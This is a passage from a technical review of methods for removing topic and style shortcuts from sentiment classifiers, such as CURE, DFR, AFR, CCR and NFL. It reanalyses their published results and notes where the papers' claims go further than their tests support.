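SCISSOR breaks up clusters without using information about what their texts have in common. CURE (Kocak et al., Findings of EMNLP 2025) instead starts with a topic label for every training text and trains small networks to remove whatever a topic classifier can detect. On a test where topic barely predicts sentiment, this raised accuracy by about two points in most cases and by nearly five in one. However, the training losses can fall to zero while topic information remains in the embedding, and the paper reports no test that would detect this.

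### Four small networks and a head

CURE keeps the encoder frozen and trains the other parts in stages. Here x is the embedding of a text:

1. A topic classifier learns to predict the topic from x, with the usual loss of −log P(correct topic). Its weights then stay fixed.
2. A content extractor f turns x into a filtered embedding f(x). Its first goal is to make the topic classifier give all C topics the same probability. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, Σ P(c) · log [P(c) / (1/C)], where P(c) is the probability of topic c given f(x).
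3. A reversal network g tries to rebuild the original embedding from the filtered one. Its loss is ‖g(f(x)) − x‖². The extractor's own loss includes the same term, multiplied by a weight λ, so the extractor pays for discarding anything that g needs. The two networks take turns training.
4. A debiasing module q maps both x and f(x) into a new space and learns to make the results similar. Its loss is max(0, 1 − cos(q(x), q(f(x))) − M), where cos is the cosine similarity.
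5. The classification head learns to predict sentiment from q(x).

With four topics, the loss in step 2 is 0.45 if the classifier outputs 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and zero if it outputs 25% for each. The temperature τ in the published formula has no effect on training, although it supposedly controls how strongly the output must match the uniform distribution. Because the probabilities add up to 1, τ only adds a constant to the loss.

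The margin M in step 4 sets how much the two vectors may differ. With M = 0.1, the loss is zero once their similarity reaches 0.9. Developers who want to strengthen a topic cue can reverse the loss to push the vectors apart.

Kocak and colleagues describe step 5 in two ways. In the main text, they train the module q and the head together on the sentiment loss alone, but in the step-by-step algorithm they train only the head. The difference matters because the training data still contain the shortcut, so training q on the sentiment loss can make it encode topic information again.

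### Accuracy on the shifted test

The classifiers trained on the topics most predictive of sentiment, and the shifted test used the least predictive ones. The table gives accuracies in per cent. One of the two rival methods, focal loss, gives less weight to examples that the classifier already gets right with confidence. The other is RAZOR, the rewriting method from the SCISSOR comparison.

| Encoder and data | No debiasing | Focal loss | RAZOR | CURE |
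|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 81.67 | 81.33 | 80.83 | 84.00 |
| MPNet, IMDB | 79.33 | 79.00 | 79.00 | 81.50 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 78.83 | 79.33 | 78.67 | 83.50 |
| DistilBERT, Yelp | 89.75 | 90.25 | 90.75 | 92.00 |
| MPNet, Yelp | 89.00 | 90.25 | 90.75 | 90.75 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 89.25 | 89.00 | 89.50 | 91.50 |

CURE has the highest accuracy in five rows and ties with RAZOR in the sixth. Its gains over no debiasing are small in absolute numbers. The IMDB accuracies are all multiples of a sixth of a percentage point, which suggests a test set of 600 reviews. If so, CURE classified 13 to 28 more reviews correctly. On Yelp, where the test set appears to have 400 sentences, it classified seven to nine more correctly. Few of these gains would be convincing alone. All six are positive, which strengthens the evidence, but the three encoders were tested on the same texts, so their results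 are not independent.

The baselines are also weak. Focal loss was designed for data in which some labels are rare, but the sentiment labels here are balanced. Kocak and colleagues explain their choice of baselines by saying that no model-based debiasing methods existed, which overlooks INLP and LEACE. Either method could have used the same topic labels, and LEACE would have required only a closed-form calculation.

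The 10-point F1 gain on IMDB reported in the paper's abstract is for RoBERTa, whose F1 rose from 74.85 to 84.51. F1 rose by about two points for DistilBERT and about one point for MPNet.

Even for RoBERTa, the figure exaggerates the improvement. Accuracy and F1 together determine how many errors of each kind a classifier made. If the test had 300 reviews of each label, as its balanced design suggests, RoBERTa did this:

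| RoBERTa on IMDB | Positive reviews recognised | Negative reviews recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 189 of 300 | 284 of 300 |
| CURE | 270 of 300 | 231 of 300 |

The classifier leaned towards "negative" without debiasing and towards "positive" with CURE. This shift raises the reported F1, which covers only the positive label. F1 averaged over both labels rose by about five points, similar to the rise in accuracy.

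A developer might have achieved much of this by adding a constant to the scores. If the scores of positive and negative reviews follow normal distributions with equal spread, the first row of the table implies that the undebiased classifier would reach about 83.5% with the best threshold, the same as CURE's measured accuracy. CURE with its own best threshold would reach about 84.4%. This is a rough estimate, and the original lean may itself have come from the shortcut. The same calculation leaves CURE a gain of about two points in three of the other five combinations, but only 0.5 points for MPNet on Yelp and 0.1 for DistilBERT on Yelp. Part of CURE's measured advantage on Yelp may therefore also come from a better-placed threshold.

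Kocak and colleagues also tried Llama 3 with one billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 70.67% to 73.83% on IMDB and from 93.25% to 93.50% on Yelp, where the gain amounts to one more sentence classified correctly.

### Removing the reversal network

The ablation repeats the shifted test without the reversal network, so nothing penalises the extractor for discarding content:

| Encoder | Yelp, without | Yelp, with | IMDB, without | IMDB, with |
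|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 79.75 | 91.50 | 81.33 | 83.50 |
| MPNet | 90.25 | 90.75 | 79.83 | 81.50 |
| DistilBERT | 91.50 | 92.00 | 80.83 | 84.00 |

Accuracy fell in every case, but only RoBERTa on Yelp lost more than four points. Kocak and colleagues suspect that the extractor then maps all texts to similar vectors. This would easily confuse the topic classifier, since identical vectors contain no information about topic, but they contain none about sentiment either. The team also found that many of the extractor's weights had shrunk towards zero.

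The large drop seems to fall short of a total collapse, which would bring accuracy down to 50%. If we again assume equal numbers of both labels, the accuracy and F1 imply that this classifier correctly labelled 199 of 200 positive sentences and 120 of 200 negative ones. It evidently still separated the two fairly well but put the boundary in the wrong place. With a better threshold, it might have scored around 90%.

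A more informative ablation would keep all the networks and switch off the topic loss. CURE's debiasing module adds about 1.2 million trainable weights between the encoder and the head, so part of the gain could come from the larger network, as with SCISSOR. Accuracy also rose on the in-distribution test, which fits that explanation.

### Training time and the topic labels

CURE enlarges RoBERTa by about 2%, from 125 to 127.96 million parameters. The extractor adds 1.78 million and the debiasing module adds 1.18 million. The extractor's size is hard to reconcile with its description as two linear layers plus a Transformer layer, each 768 units wide. It equals about three weight matrices of that width, and a standard attention layer alone has four. Classifying a new text takes about one millisecond with or without CURE.

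Training with CURE takes about five times as long as ordinary training. On one Nvidia A100 processor, the team measured 11 milliseconds per text for plain RoBERTa, 59 for CURE and over 600 for RAZOR. At those rates, 100,000 texts take 18 minutes, 98 minutes and nearly 17 hours respectively. The claim that CURE cuts training time to a tenth is therefore a comparison with RAZOR.

The 59 milliseconds presumably don't include the time GPT-4o takes to label every training text. If each request took half a second, labelling 100,000 texts one at a time would take about 14 hours, almost as long as RAZOR takes. Kocak and colleagues treat the labelling as one-time preprocessing and note that human labels could replace GPT-4o's.

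For the same reason, calling CURE "unsupervised" is misleading. No person has to label the topics, but the topic classifier learns from a label for every text, just as LEACE does. The developer also has to decide in advance to remove topic information, because the instructions to GPT-4o specify topic. Removing a Shakespearean style would require different instructions and new labels.

### How the topic can survive

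Topic information can remain learnable even when the topic classifier is maximally uncertain, contrary to what Kocak and colleagues write. The classifier is trained on the original embeddings and isn't updated on the filtered ones, so the extractor can make it uncertain by moving topic information to parts of the embedding the classifier doesn't use.

Suppose an embedding has three coordinates. The first is the sentiment, the second is +1 for food and −1 for service, and the third is always zero. The topic classifier reads only the second. The extractor then swaps the second and third coordinates:

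| Positive review about | Original | Probability of "food" | Filtered | Probability of "food" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | (1, 1, 0) | 98% | (1, 0, 1) | 50% |
| Service | (1, −1, 0) | 2% | (1, 0, −1) | 50% |

The topic loss is now zero, and the reconstruction loss is also zero because the reversal network can swap the coordinates back. But a new probe can predict the topic from the third coordinate without error. Topic information could be hidden the same way in real embeddings, because a linear classifier for ten topics responds to at most nine directions, and an embedding from RoBERTa's smaller version has 768 dimensions.

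The reversal network encourages such hiding because it has to rebuild the whole original embedding, including the topic, from f(x) alone. If the reconstruction is perfect, the old topic classifier works as well on the rebuilt embedding as it did on the original. The autoencoder by Simai and colleagues avoids this conflict by giving its decoder the attribute label. Kocak and colleagues concluded that topic and other information are not fully entangled because both of the extractor's losses converge, but an extractor that hides the topic would produce the same loss curves.

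Step 4 can still leave topic information in the vectors. In the example, a debiasing module that keeps the first coordinate and adds the other two together turns both versions of the food review into (1, 1) and both versions of the service review into (1, −1). The original and filtered vectors then match exactly, so the loss is zero, but the second coordinate still distinguishes food from service.

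Only a newly trained probe could show this, and it would need unbiased data, because sentiment alone predicts the topic of 80% of the invented reviews about food and waiting times. The paper reports no such probe. The only evidence it gives about the classifier's internals is a comparison of word contributions for a single sentence, "the service was great", which is too little to count as a test. With DistilBERT, "service" and "great" counted about equally towards a positive label, while with CURE "great" counted more.

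### What a new probe found elsewhere

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran the missing check on a related method, adversarial training. An encoder learns a task while a second network, the adversary, learns to predict a hidden attribute from the encoder's output. The encoder minimises its task loss minus the adversary's loss, so its objective improves as the adversary's predictions get worse. Unlike CURE's topic classifier, the adversary keeps learning, so it can still detect the attribute if the encoder starts to represent it differently.

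The data were tweets, and the tasks were to predict their sentiment or whether they mentioned another user. The hidden attributes were the author's race (inferred from dialect), gender or age. After training, the adversary's accuracy was around 50%, which is chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output:

| Task | Attribute | New classifier, ordinary training | New classifier, adversarial training |
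|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first row, the adversary had scored 49.0%, although the new classifier had the same architecture and data. Adversarial training removed 59% of the attribute's predictability above chance in that case, but only 16% for gender. Larger adversaries, a heavier weight on the adversary's loss, and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed the attribute completely.

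The encoder was a small recurrent network, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about RoBERTa. A later method may also do better. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) includes a theoretical analysis in which, under certain conditions, adversarial training converges without leaking the attribute. But if an adversary that adapts can miss this much, a fixed one is likely to miss more.

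To handle biased data, Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested the probe on sets in which the attribute and the task label were unrelated, so it could not score well by detecting sentiment. The same design would work for CURE, with equal numbers of positive and negative texts on each topic. A probe that recovered the topic would not invalidate the accuracy gains, because the classifier head may ignore topic information that is still present. But it would cast doubt on whether removing that information explains the gains.

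### Separating content from style with fewer labels

Two related methods split the embedding into parts instead of filtering it. In both, "content" is what the developer decides to keep fixed or predict, and "style" is the rest. They need different supervision from CURE, and their data are more artificial:

| Method | Supervision | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | sentiment label and GPT-4o topic for every text | real reviews, selected by topic |
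| CLEAR | content labels | images, some with added colours or distortions |
| Content–style separation | pairs with the same content and pairs with the same style | template sentences, headlines, generated reviews |

Sun, Goldstein and Engelhard (2025), in *CLEAR*, start with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short random vector and rebuilds the image from it. They divide the vector into a content part and a style part. For each image, they add up its similarities to images with the same label (call this sum S) and to images with other labels (D), with each similarity passed through an exponential function. The two extra losses are:

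- for the content part, −log [S / (S + D)], which pulls images with the same label together
- for the style part, −log [D / (S + D)], which pulls images with different labels together

If S is 6 and D is 2, the content loss is 0.29 and the style loss is 1.39. Sun and colleagues call the style loss pair-switching because it swaps the roles of matching and non-matching pairs. After training, they combined the content part of one image with the style part of another to show that the split had worked, but the method does not train on such combinations.

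They prove that the style loss exceeds I − log N, where I is the mutual information between the style part and the label, and N is the number of images in a batch. This bound offers little assurance, because I is at most 0.69 with two labels, while log N is 4.6 with 100 images. The bound is then negative, so any positive loss satisfies it.

The experiments are more encouraging. On tissue images from hospitals that were not in the training data, CLEAR detected tumours with an AUROC of 0.832, compared with 0.713 for an ordinary image classifier. Another experiment, on handwritten digits with added distortions, measured how much better the content part predicts the label than the style part does. The score was 0.305 with both the content loss and pair-switching, 0.265 with the content loss alone, and 0 with neither, so most of the separation came from the content loss.

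Sun and colleagues tested CLEAR only on images, and biased reviews would be a hard case for it. If 90% of positive reviews are formal and 90% of negative ones are informal, formality predicts the label, so the content loss rewards putting formality into the content part and the style loss penalises leaving it in the style part. The method can't learn from content labels alone that sentiment matters and formality doesn't. Labels and styles are less easily confused when there are ten digits and several of them share a distortion.

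### Template reviews and real headlines

Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, separate content from style as part of a method for finding out which features of a text influence an outcome. One network extracts a content embedding and another a style embedding. Training combines four losses:

- Texts with the same content should have similar content embeddings.
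- Texts with the same style should have similar style embeddings.
- A third network should be able to rebuild the original embedding from the two parts.
- Any content embedding should be compatible with any style embedding.

Wibisono and Wang prove that the first three are enough for perfect separation if all of them reach zero and content and style are statistically independent. Here the reconstruction requirement does not conflict with the others, because the information missing from one part is available in the other.

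They tested this on sentences such as "This pumpkin is fabulous and glorious." The content is the food or drink, and the "style" is whether the adjectives are positive or negative, which is what a sentiment classifier has to predict. New probes, trained after the separation, had these accuracies:

| Embedding | Food or drink | Positive or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Content part | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Style part | 0.52 | 1.00 |
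| Earlier style embedding (2025) | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Earlier style embedding (2022) | 0.96 | 1.00 |

A sentiment classifier that used only the style part could hardly learn to associate food with praise. CURE lacks this kind of evidence, and the comparison with the earlier embeddings shows that not all embeddings produce this result. But the sentences all follow one template, and food and drink were equally likely to get praise, so there was no spurious correlation to remove. Wibisono and Wang say that separating style from topic would be difficult, if not impossible, if all the positive reviews were about food and all the negative ones about drinks.

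The method did worse on 20,000 real news headlines. To make the training pairs, Llama 3.1 8B wrote one headline with the same content as each original and one with the same style. The networks rebuilt the embeddings well, but the style part mostly captured grammatical structure. Combining the content of a headline about Western Australians and their lettuce with the style of one about investing in sustainable food produced "How to farm in Australian wildlife: Sexy New Zealand."

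One-sentence restaurant reviews written by the same language model gave intermediate results. This time sentiment counted as part of the content, as it would in a classifier meant to ignore style. The team rewrote ten reviews in 100 styles each and scored the sentiment of each rewrite from −2 to 2. For nine of the ten reviews, the average score had the right sign, though one average was only −0.07. Rewrites of the tenth, a complaint about oversalted chicken, averaged +0.53.

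## Changing the final classifier instead of the embedding

Erasure, prompts, triplets and topic filters are all meant to remove an unwanted attribute from the embedding. A simpler idea is to leave it there and train a head that ignores it. This can work only if standard training also puts the useful features into the embedding. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that it usually does. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where every waterbird had a water background and every landbird a land background. On test pictures that mixed birds and backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. On pictures with a plain grey background, the same network reached 94%, almost as high as one trained on balanced backgrounds (94.7%). The network had learned to recognise the birds, but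 its head put too much weight on the background.

### DFR: a new head from balanced data

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this finding into a method called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

1. Fine-tune the encoder and head in the standard way on all the training data.
2. Take a small separate set with group labels, and drop examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest.
3. Discard the old head and train a new one on this balanced set, without changing the encoder.

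The team repeated the last two steps with ten random subsets and averaged the weights. With BERT, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments, where it matched Group DRO with fewer group labels. Separate data worked much better than reusing the training data, probably because a fine-tuned encoder already separates its own training examples almost perfectly, including the exceptions to the shortcut.

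The new head can only use what the encoder has kept. In one of the team's artificial datasets, each picture combined an easy handwritten digit with a harder photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, a new head could not distinguish cars from trucks well. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) argues that networks sometimes discard useful attributes towards the last layer. Its method trains the head on selected features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

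A head can also favour a spurious feature just because the feature varies a lot. Most heads train with a penalty on squared weights. A feature with five times the spread needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the score, so it incurs one twenty-fifth of the penalty. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage by rescaling the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance. This needs no group labels, and it raised worst-group accuracy on the bird pictures by 13.5 points. On MultiNLI, the paper's only text dataset, it made no significant difference to a standard head, to DFR or to AFR (described below).

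### JTT and AFR: finding the exceptions from mistakes

DFR needs group labels for the balanced set. Two other methods look for the exceptions among the examples that a first classifier gets wrong. JTT, short for Just Train Twice, retrains the whole model:

1. Train a classifier for a short time.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second classifier, counting each of these examples several times.

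Training of the first classifier has to stop early, because a fully trained one may fit every example and leave no mistakes to collect. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point and the number of repeats by checking worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels, and found these labels essential.

Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), by Qiu and colleagues, retrains only the head:

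1. Fine-tune a classifier on 80% of the training data until it fits them.
2. Run it on the other 20% and record p, the probability it gives to the correct label.
3. Retrain the head on this 20%, with each example weighted in proportion to e^(−γp) and divided by the number of examples with its label. A penalty keeps the new head close to the old one.

With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.2 counts 20 times as much as one with p = 0.95. The encoder was not trained on the held-out 20%, so its mistakes there are informative even after full training. AFR also uses group labels to choose its settings, but on the bird pictures five examples with group labels were nearly enough.

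Qiu and colleagues compared the methods, partly with results from earlier papers. The accuracies are for the worst group, and the training times are averages over their datasets:

| Method | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.9% | 57.4% | 1 |
| JTT | 72.6% | 69.3% | about 3 |
| AFR | 73.4% | 68.7% | 1.06 |
| DFR | 74.7% | 70.1% | not reported |

These methods date from 2021 to 2023. More recently, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) weights each example by how well it matches a reference distribution, and reports competitive results on CivilComments.

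The first classifier's mistakes are an imperfect way to identify groups. On a set of celebrity photographs, Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find weights that would balance the groups, using only that classifier's predictions and the correct labels. The network failed, so a better formula for calculating weights from the same information would not have solved the problem. Reviews that are hard to classify because they are lukewarm, sarcastic or mislabelled also gain weight, whatever their style.

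### How CCR works

Zhou and Zhu's Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier (CCR), published at NAACL 2025, is a three-part method that combines reweighting with an attempt to select the right features.

CCR adds a linear layer to BERT that reduces the embedding to 128 numbers for Yelp or 150 for the beer reviews. It then fine-tunes the whole model with a penalty on the covariance between these numbers, so that each one should represent a different feature. This cannot fully separate sentiment from style if the two correlate in the training data. In Yelp-Author-Style, a set of two-star and four-star reviews rewritten in the style of Hemingway or Shakespeare, sentiment and style have a correlation of about 0.49. If one number represented only sentiment and another only style, they would have the same correlation, so the penalty would push the model away from separating them this way.

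**Selecting features.** CCR then freezes everything except the head. For each feature j, it compares the normal output with the output when that feature is set to zero. It wants features that are both necessary and sufficient, meaning that the classifier gives the correct label with the feature and a wrong one without it. The probability of this is at least

PNS_j = max(0, P(correct label with j) − P(correct label without j)).

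The last term of the published formula uses the probability of a *wrong* label, which must be a misprint. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 with or without a feature, the feature is useless and should score 0. The published formula would give it 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of a positive review for its sentiment, and adds 1 if it is in the usual style or subtracts 1 if it is in the rare style:

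| Positive review | P(correct) | Without sentiment | Without style | PNS, sentiment | PNS, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual style | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Rare style | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0 |

For reviews in the usual style, the shortcut scores above zero because removing it makes the classifier less certain of a correct answer. Only the rare reviews that break this pattern show that it is a shortcut. The "counterfactual" changes the input to the classifier's head rather than the review itself, so it measures only what the classifier relies on. Any other information has to come from the training labels. CCR therefore depends on counterexamples as much as AFR does.

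CCR's way of combining the scores is also questionable. It rewards a high average of log PNS_j over all features, and this average rises fastest when a low score improves. That encourages the head to make every feature matter a little, even though the goal is to select a few.

**Inverse propensity weighting** weights each review by 1/(K · P(s | y)), where K is the number of styles and P(s | y), the propensity, is the probability that a review with label y has style s. This gives every style the same total weight within a label. For example, Yelp-Author-Style has 684 two-star reviews in Hemingway's style and 214 in Shakespeare's. The propensities are 0.76 and 0.24, so the weights are 0.66 and 2.10, and each style has a total weight of 449.

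Without style labels, CCR has to estimate the propensities. It treats the reviews that the first classifier gets right as one style and the rest as the other. Suppose the classifier misjudges 6% of the Hemingway reviews and 15% of the Shakespeare ones, roughly its error rates on the test set. That makes 41 and 32 mistakes. Each mistake gets a weight of 6.15, and each correct answer gets 0.54:

| Two-star reviews | Share of reviews | Share of weight, true styles | Share of weight, CCR's estimate |
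|---|---|---|---|
| Hemingway | 76% | 50% | 67% |
| Shakespeare | 24% | 50% | 33% |

The estimate moves the weights only about a third of the way to balance, because most of the mistakes are in the common style. The weighting also makes training noisier. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 898 weighted reviews carry as much information as about 270 unweighted ones. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) describes the general problem that inverse weights become unstable as propensities approach 0 or 1. When a propensity is exactly 0, there are no reviews to give more weight to.

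CCR also searches for the model's mistakes in the same data used to fine-tune it. If a BERT model classified all 1,810 training reviews correctly, CCR would find no mistakes. AFR avoids this problem by using a separate 20% of the data.

The training loss for the head combines these parts. For each review it is

(1/p̂) · [−log P(correct label) − λ · average of log PNS_j],

where p̂ is the estimated propensity and λ sets the importance of feature selection.

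### CCR's results on reviews

Zhou and Zhu ran all four methods with BERT on the two review datasets:

| Method | Yelp-Author-Style, overall | Yelp, worst group | Beer, overall | Beer, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.00% | 85.00% | 95.38% | 90.00% |
| JTT | 92.10% | 85.83% | 95.54% | 90.00% |
| AFR | 92.05% | 85.42% | 95.06% | 92.00% |
| CCR | 92.60% | 88.74% | 95.30% | 93.04% |

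The worst Yelp group has roughly 235 test reviews, so JTT's gain over standard training is two more reviews classified correctly, and AFR's is one. CCR's gain of 3.7 points is about nine reviews. On the beer reviews, AFR's gain may be a single review.

Each result comes from a single run with one random seed. Another seed would give a slightly different classifier, because the seed can affect the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Qiu and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.6 points in worst-group accuracy over three AFR runs on MultiNLI, and the same over three on CivilComments. Those datasets have over 200,000 training examples each, so the variation on 1,810 reviews is probably larger. If the standard deviation were one point, two single runs of the same method would differ by up to 2.8 points in 95% of cases. JTT and AFR are therefore indistinguishable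 from standard training on Yelp. CCR's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The ablation on Yelp-Author-Style, also from single runs, gives these worst-group accuracies:

| Version | Worst group |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.00% |
| Reweighting only | 85.71% |
| Feature selection only | 85.83% |
| Separated features only | 86.58% |
| Separated features and reweighting | 87.01% |
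| Separated features and selection | 87.01% |
| All three | 88.74% |
| All three, with JTT's weights | 88.31% |
| All three, with AFR's weights | 89.16% |

The three weighting schemes differ by about one review each, so CCR's own scheme has no visible advantage. Separating the features gives the largest gain, but this happens during fine-tuning and changes the embedding, so CCR is only partly a method for the head. The two parts that change only the head each add less than a point when used alone. Zhou and Zhu varied λ on this dataset and found that worst-group accuracy was highest at 3, the value they used for the main result. If they measured these accuracies on the test reviews, the 88.74% is slightly too high.

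In the paper's SHAP analysis of the beer classifiers, the irrelevant comments on aroma or appearance contributed about a ninth as much under CCR as under standard training. This fits the claim that CCR relies less on the shortcut. However, a classifier with less extreme outputs would also have smaller SHAP values for every word, and the paper gives no figures for the relevant words.

There are no DFR results for either review dataset, although the smallest Yelp training group has 214 reviews, which would allow a balanced set of 856. DFR would have been the most direct test of whether changing only the final classifier is enough.

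### NFL: keeping the encoder close to its original state

One can also limit any damage to the embedding during fine-tuning. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, call this approach NFL, for "doN't Forget your Language". In their introductory example, a classifier might learn to treat the word "performances" as praise because it often appears in positive film reviews.

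That example is invented, but the team measured the same effect for other words. They filtered a set of Amazon reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. They then fed single words to RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning and listed the words with the most similar embeddings:

| Word | Neighbours before | Neighbours after |
|---|---|---|
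| movie | film, music, picture | disappointing, flawed, fooled |
| book | store, material, library | perfect, remarkable, benefited |
| spielberg | spiegel, rosenberg, goldberg | exquisite, important, remarkable |

The last row comes from unaltered film reviews, where 92% of the texts mentioning Spielberg are positive. To measure the drift, the team takes a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning and scores how positive they are with a classifier trained on unbiased data. The average change for "movie" was 67.4 points after biased training and 0.09 after unbiased training. For "film", which the team had not tied to a label, it was 0.03 in both cases.

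Chew and colleagues see this drift as the cause of the shortcut, but the drift may be just another way of observing the shortcut. Fine-tuning moves texts with the same predicted label closer together, so once the classifier treats "movie" as negative, a text consisting only of that word will be embedded near negative words.

NFL has four versions. One freezes the encoder completely. One adds a penalty for changing the encoder's weights, and another penalises changes in its output for each token. The fourth, prompt tuning, freezes the encoder and trains a few extra input vectors. The table gives accuracy on Amazon reviews, averaged over three runs. The last column covers only reviews that contain "book" or "movie", without the planted correlation:

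| Training | Biased test | Unbiased reviews with "book" or "movie" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| NFL, frozen encoder | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| NFL, penalty on output changes | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| NFL, penalty on weight changes | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| NFL, prompt tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| DFR, 5% of the unbiased data | 93.6% | 83.1% |
| DFR, all the unbiased data | 93.4% | 88.9% |
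| Fine-tuning on unbiased data | 94.8% | 95.6% |

DFR recovers most of the lost accuracy, which supports the claim that the embedding still contains the sentiment. It remains almost seven points below fine-tuning on unbiased data, so biased fine-tuning seems to have done some damage that a new head can't repair. Two NFL versions outperform DFR without any unbiased training data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DFR because Chew and colleagues retrained its head on a random sample of reviews, not a group-balanced set, so reviews that contradicted the shortcut had less influence than they would in standard DFR.

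NFL works here because the biased words appear in only some of the reviews. The classifier can learn sentiment from the rest, and NFL's restrictions make it harder to give "book" a new meaning. But a style affects every sentence of every review, and the original encoder already represents it, so a head can still use style when the encoder is frozen. On the worst group of Yelp-Author-Style, Gao and colleagues' standard head on the frozen encoder E5 did worse than fine-tuned BERT, although the two encoders differ in other ways.

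### When each approach should win

When the edit and the classifier head are both linear, editing the embedding has the same effect as changing the head. If a matrix P edits the embedding h and a head with weights w follows, the score is w·(Ph) = (Pᵀw)·h, which is the score from a linear head with weights Pᵀw on the original embedding. Retraining the head could in principle find the same weights, so the two approaches differ in the information they use to find them.

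Reweighting relies on counterexamples. If every positive review in the invented data is formal and every negative one informal, the sentiment and style coordinates are equal in every review, and no weighting of the reviews can determine which one a head should use. This is why AFR barely helped on the five-star Yelp reviews. On the corresponding beer reviews, where comments on aroma went with high ratings, Zhou and colleagues found that reversing this link lowered macro F1 by 15.3 points with AFR and by 12.8 points with plain BERT.

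Editing can succeed in this case if the information about style comes from a source other than the biased reviews. A developer could learn the formality direction from GYAFC's matched sentences, or describe the style in a prompt as PRIFT does, and then delete the style coordinate. Estimating the direction from the biased reviews would not help. TC-LEACE, for example, compares formal and informal reviews with the same sentiment, so it also needs counterexamples.

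Editing the embedding also requires that the attribute be separable from the task. Suppose sentiment moves a review one unit in either direction, with random noise of 0.5. If the style direction is perpendicular to sentiment, sentiment accuracy is 97.7% after deleting it. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, deletion leaves only 60% of the sentiment signal, and accuracy falls to 88.5% in every group. A head trained on balanced groups could keep part of the shared signal and average about 92% accuracy, but it would reach only 85% on reviews where style and sentiment conflict.

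Retraining the head is the obvious first choice when there are a few hundred counterexamples and only one classifier to repair, preferably using a small balanced set with group labels. JTT and AFR are worth trying when the shortcut is unknown, provided that the first classifier's mistakes are mostly on counterexamples. Editing the embedding makes more sense when there are no counterexamples or when many heads will share the embeddings.

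## What debiasing costs in task accuracy

A classifier that stops using a shortcut loses information that helps it on data like its training data. How much accuracy it loses depends on the goal and on how reliable the shortcut is compared with the rest of the text. Ignoring a style often lowers accuracy only slightly, but making predictions statistically independent of that style can lower it a great deal.

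### When style outweighs content

In the 1,000 invented reviews, style predicts the correct label 90% of the time. Suppose the classifier also has a content cue, such as the balance of kind and unkind words, that is right 85% of the time and is wrong equally often in formal and informal reviews with the same label.

The best classifier for these data adds the log-odds from style, ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and content, ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. When the two cues agree, it gives the label they indicate a probability of 98%. When they conflict, the label indicated by style is favored by 0.46 in log-odds, a probability of 61%.

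| Style cue | Content cue | Reviews | Best classifier | Content only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 765 | right | right |
| Right | Wrong | 135 | right | wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 85 | wrong | right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | wrong | wrong |

The best classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and a classifier that uses only content labels 850 correctly. When style and content disagree, the best classifier always follows style, so it assigns the same labels as the rule "formal means positive", and content affects only its confidence. If style and sentiment are unrelated in the test data, its accuracy drops to 50%, while the content-only classifier still scores 85%. Ignoring style therefore lowers accuracy by 5 points in distribution and raises it by 35 points on the shifted test.

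If style agrees with the label only 80% of the time, its log-odds fall to 1.39, and the best classifier follows content whenever the two disagree. That classifier scores 85% on both tests, so ignoring style does not lower accuracy. Standard training would still give style some weight, because using both cues lowers the average loss from 0.42 to 0.32, but the weight is too small to change any predicted label.

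Real reviews vary in clarity, so style can decide the vague ones even when the correlation is weak. Suppose content is right for 97% of the clear reviews, which make up 90% of the data, and for 60% of the vague ones. Let style agree with the label 74% of the time, as in Yelp-Author-Style. The best classifier then follows style only in the vague reviews:

| | In-distribution | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
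| Content and style | 94.7% | 87.3% |
| Content only | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Here, ignoring style costs 1.4 points of overall accuracy and gains 6 points in the worst group.

### Ignoring a style and erasing it

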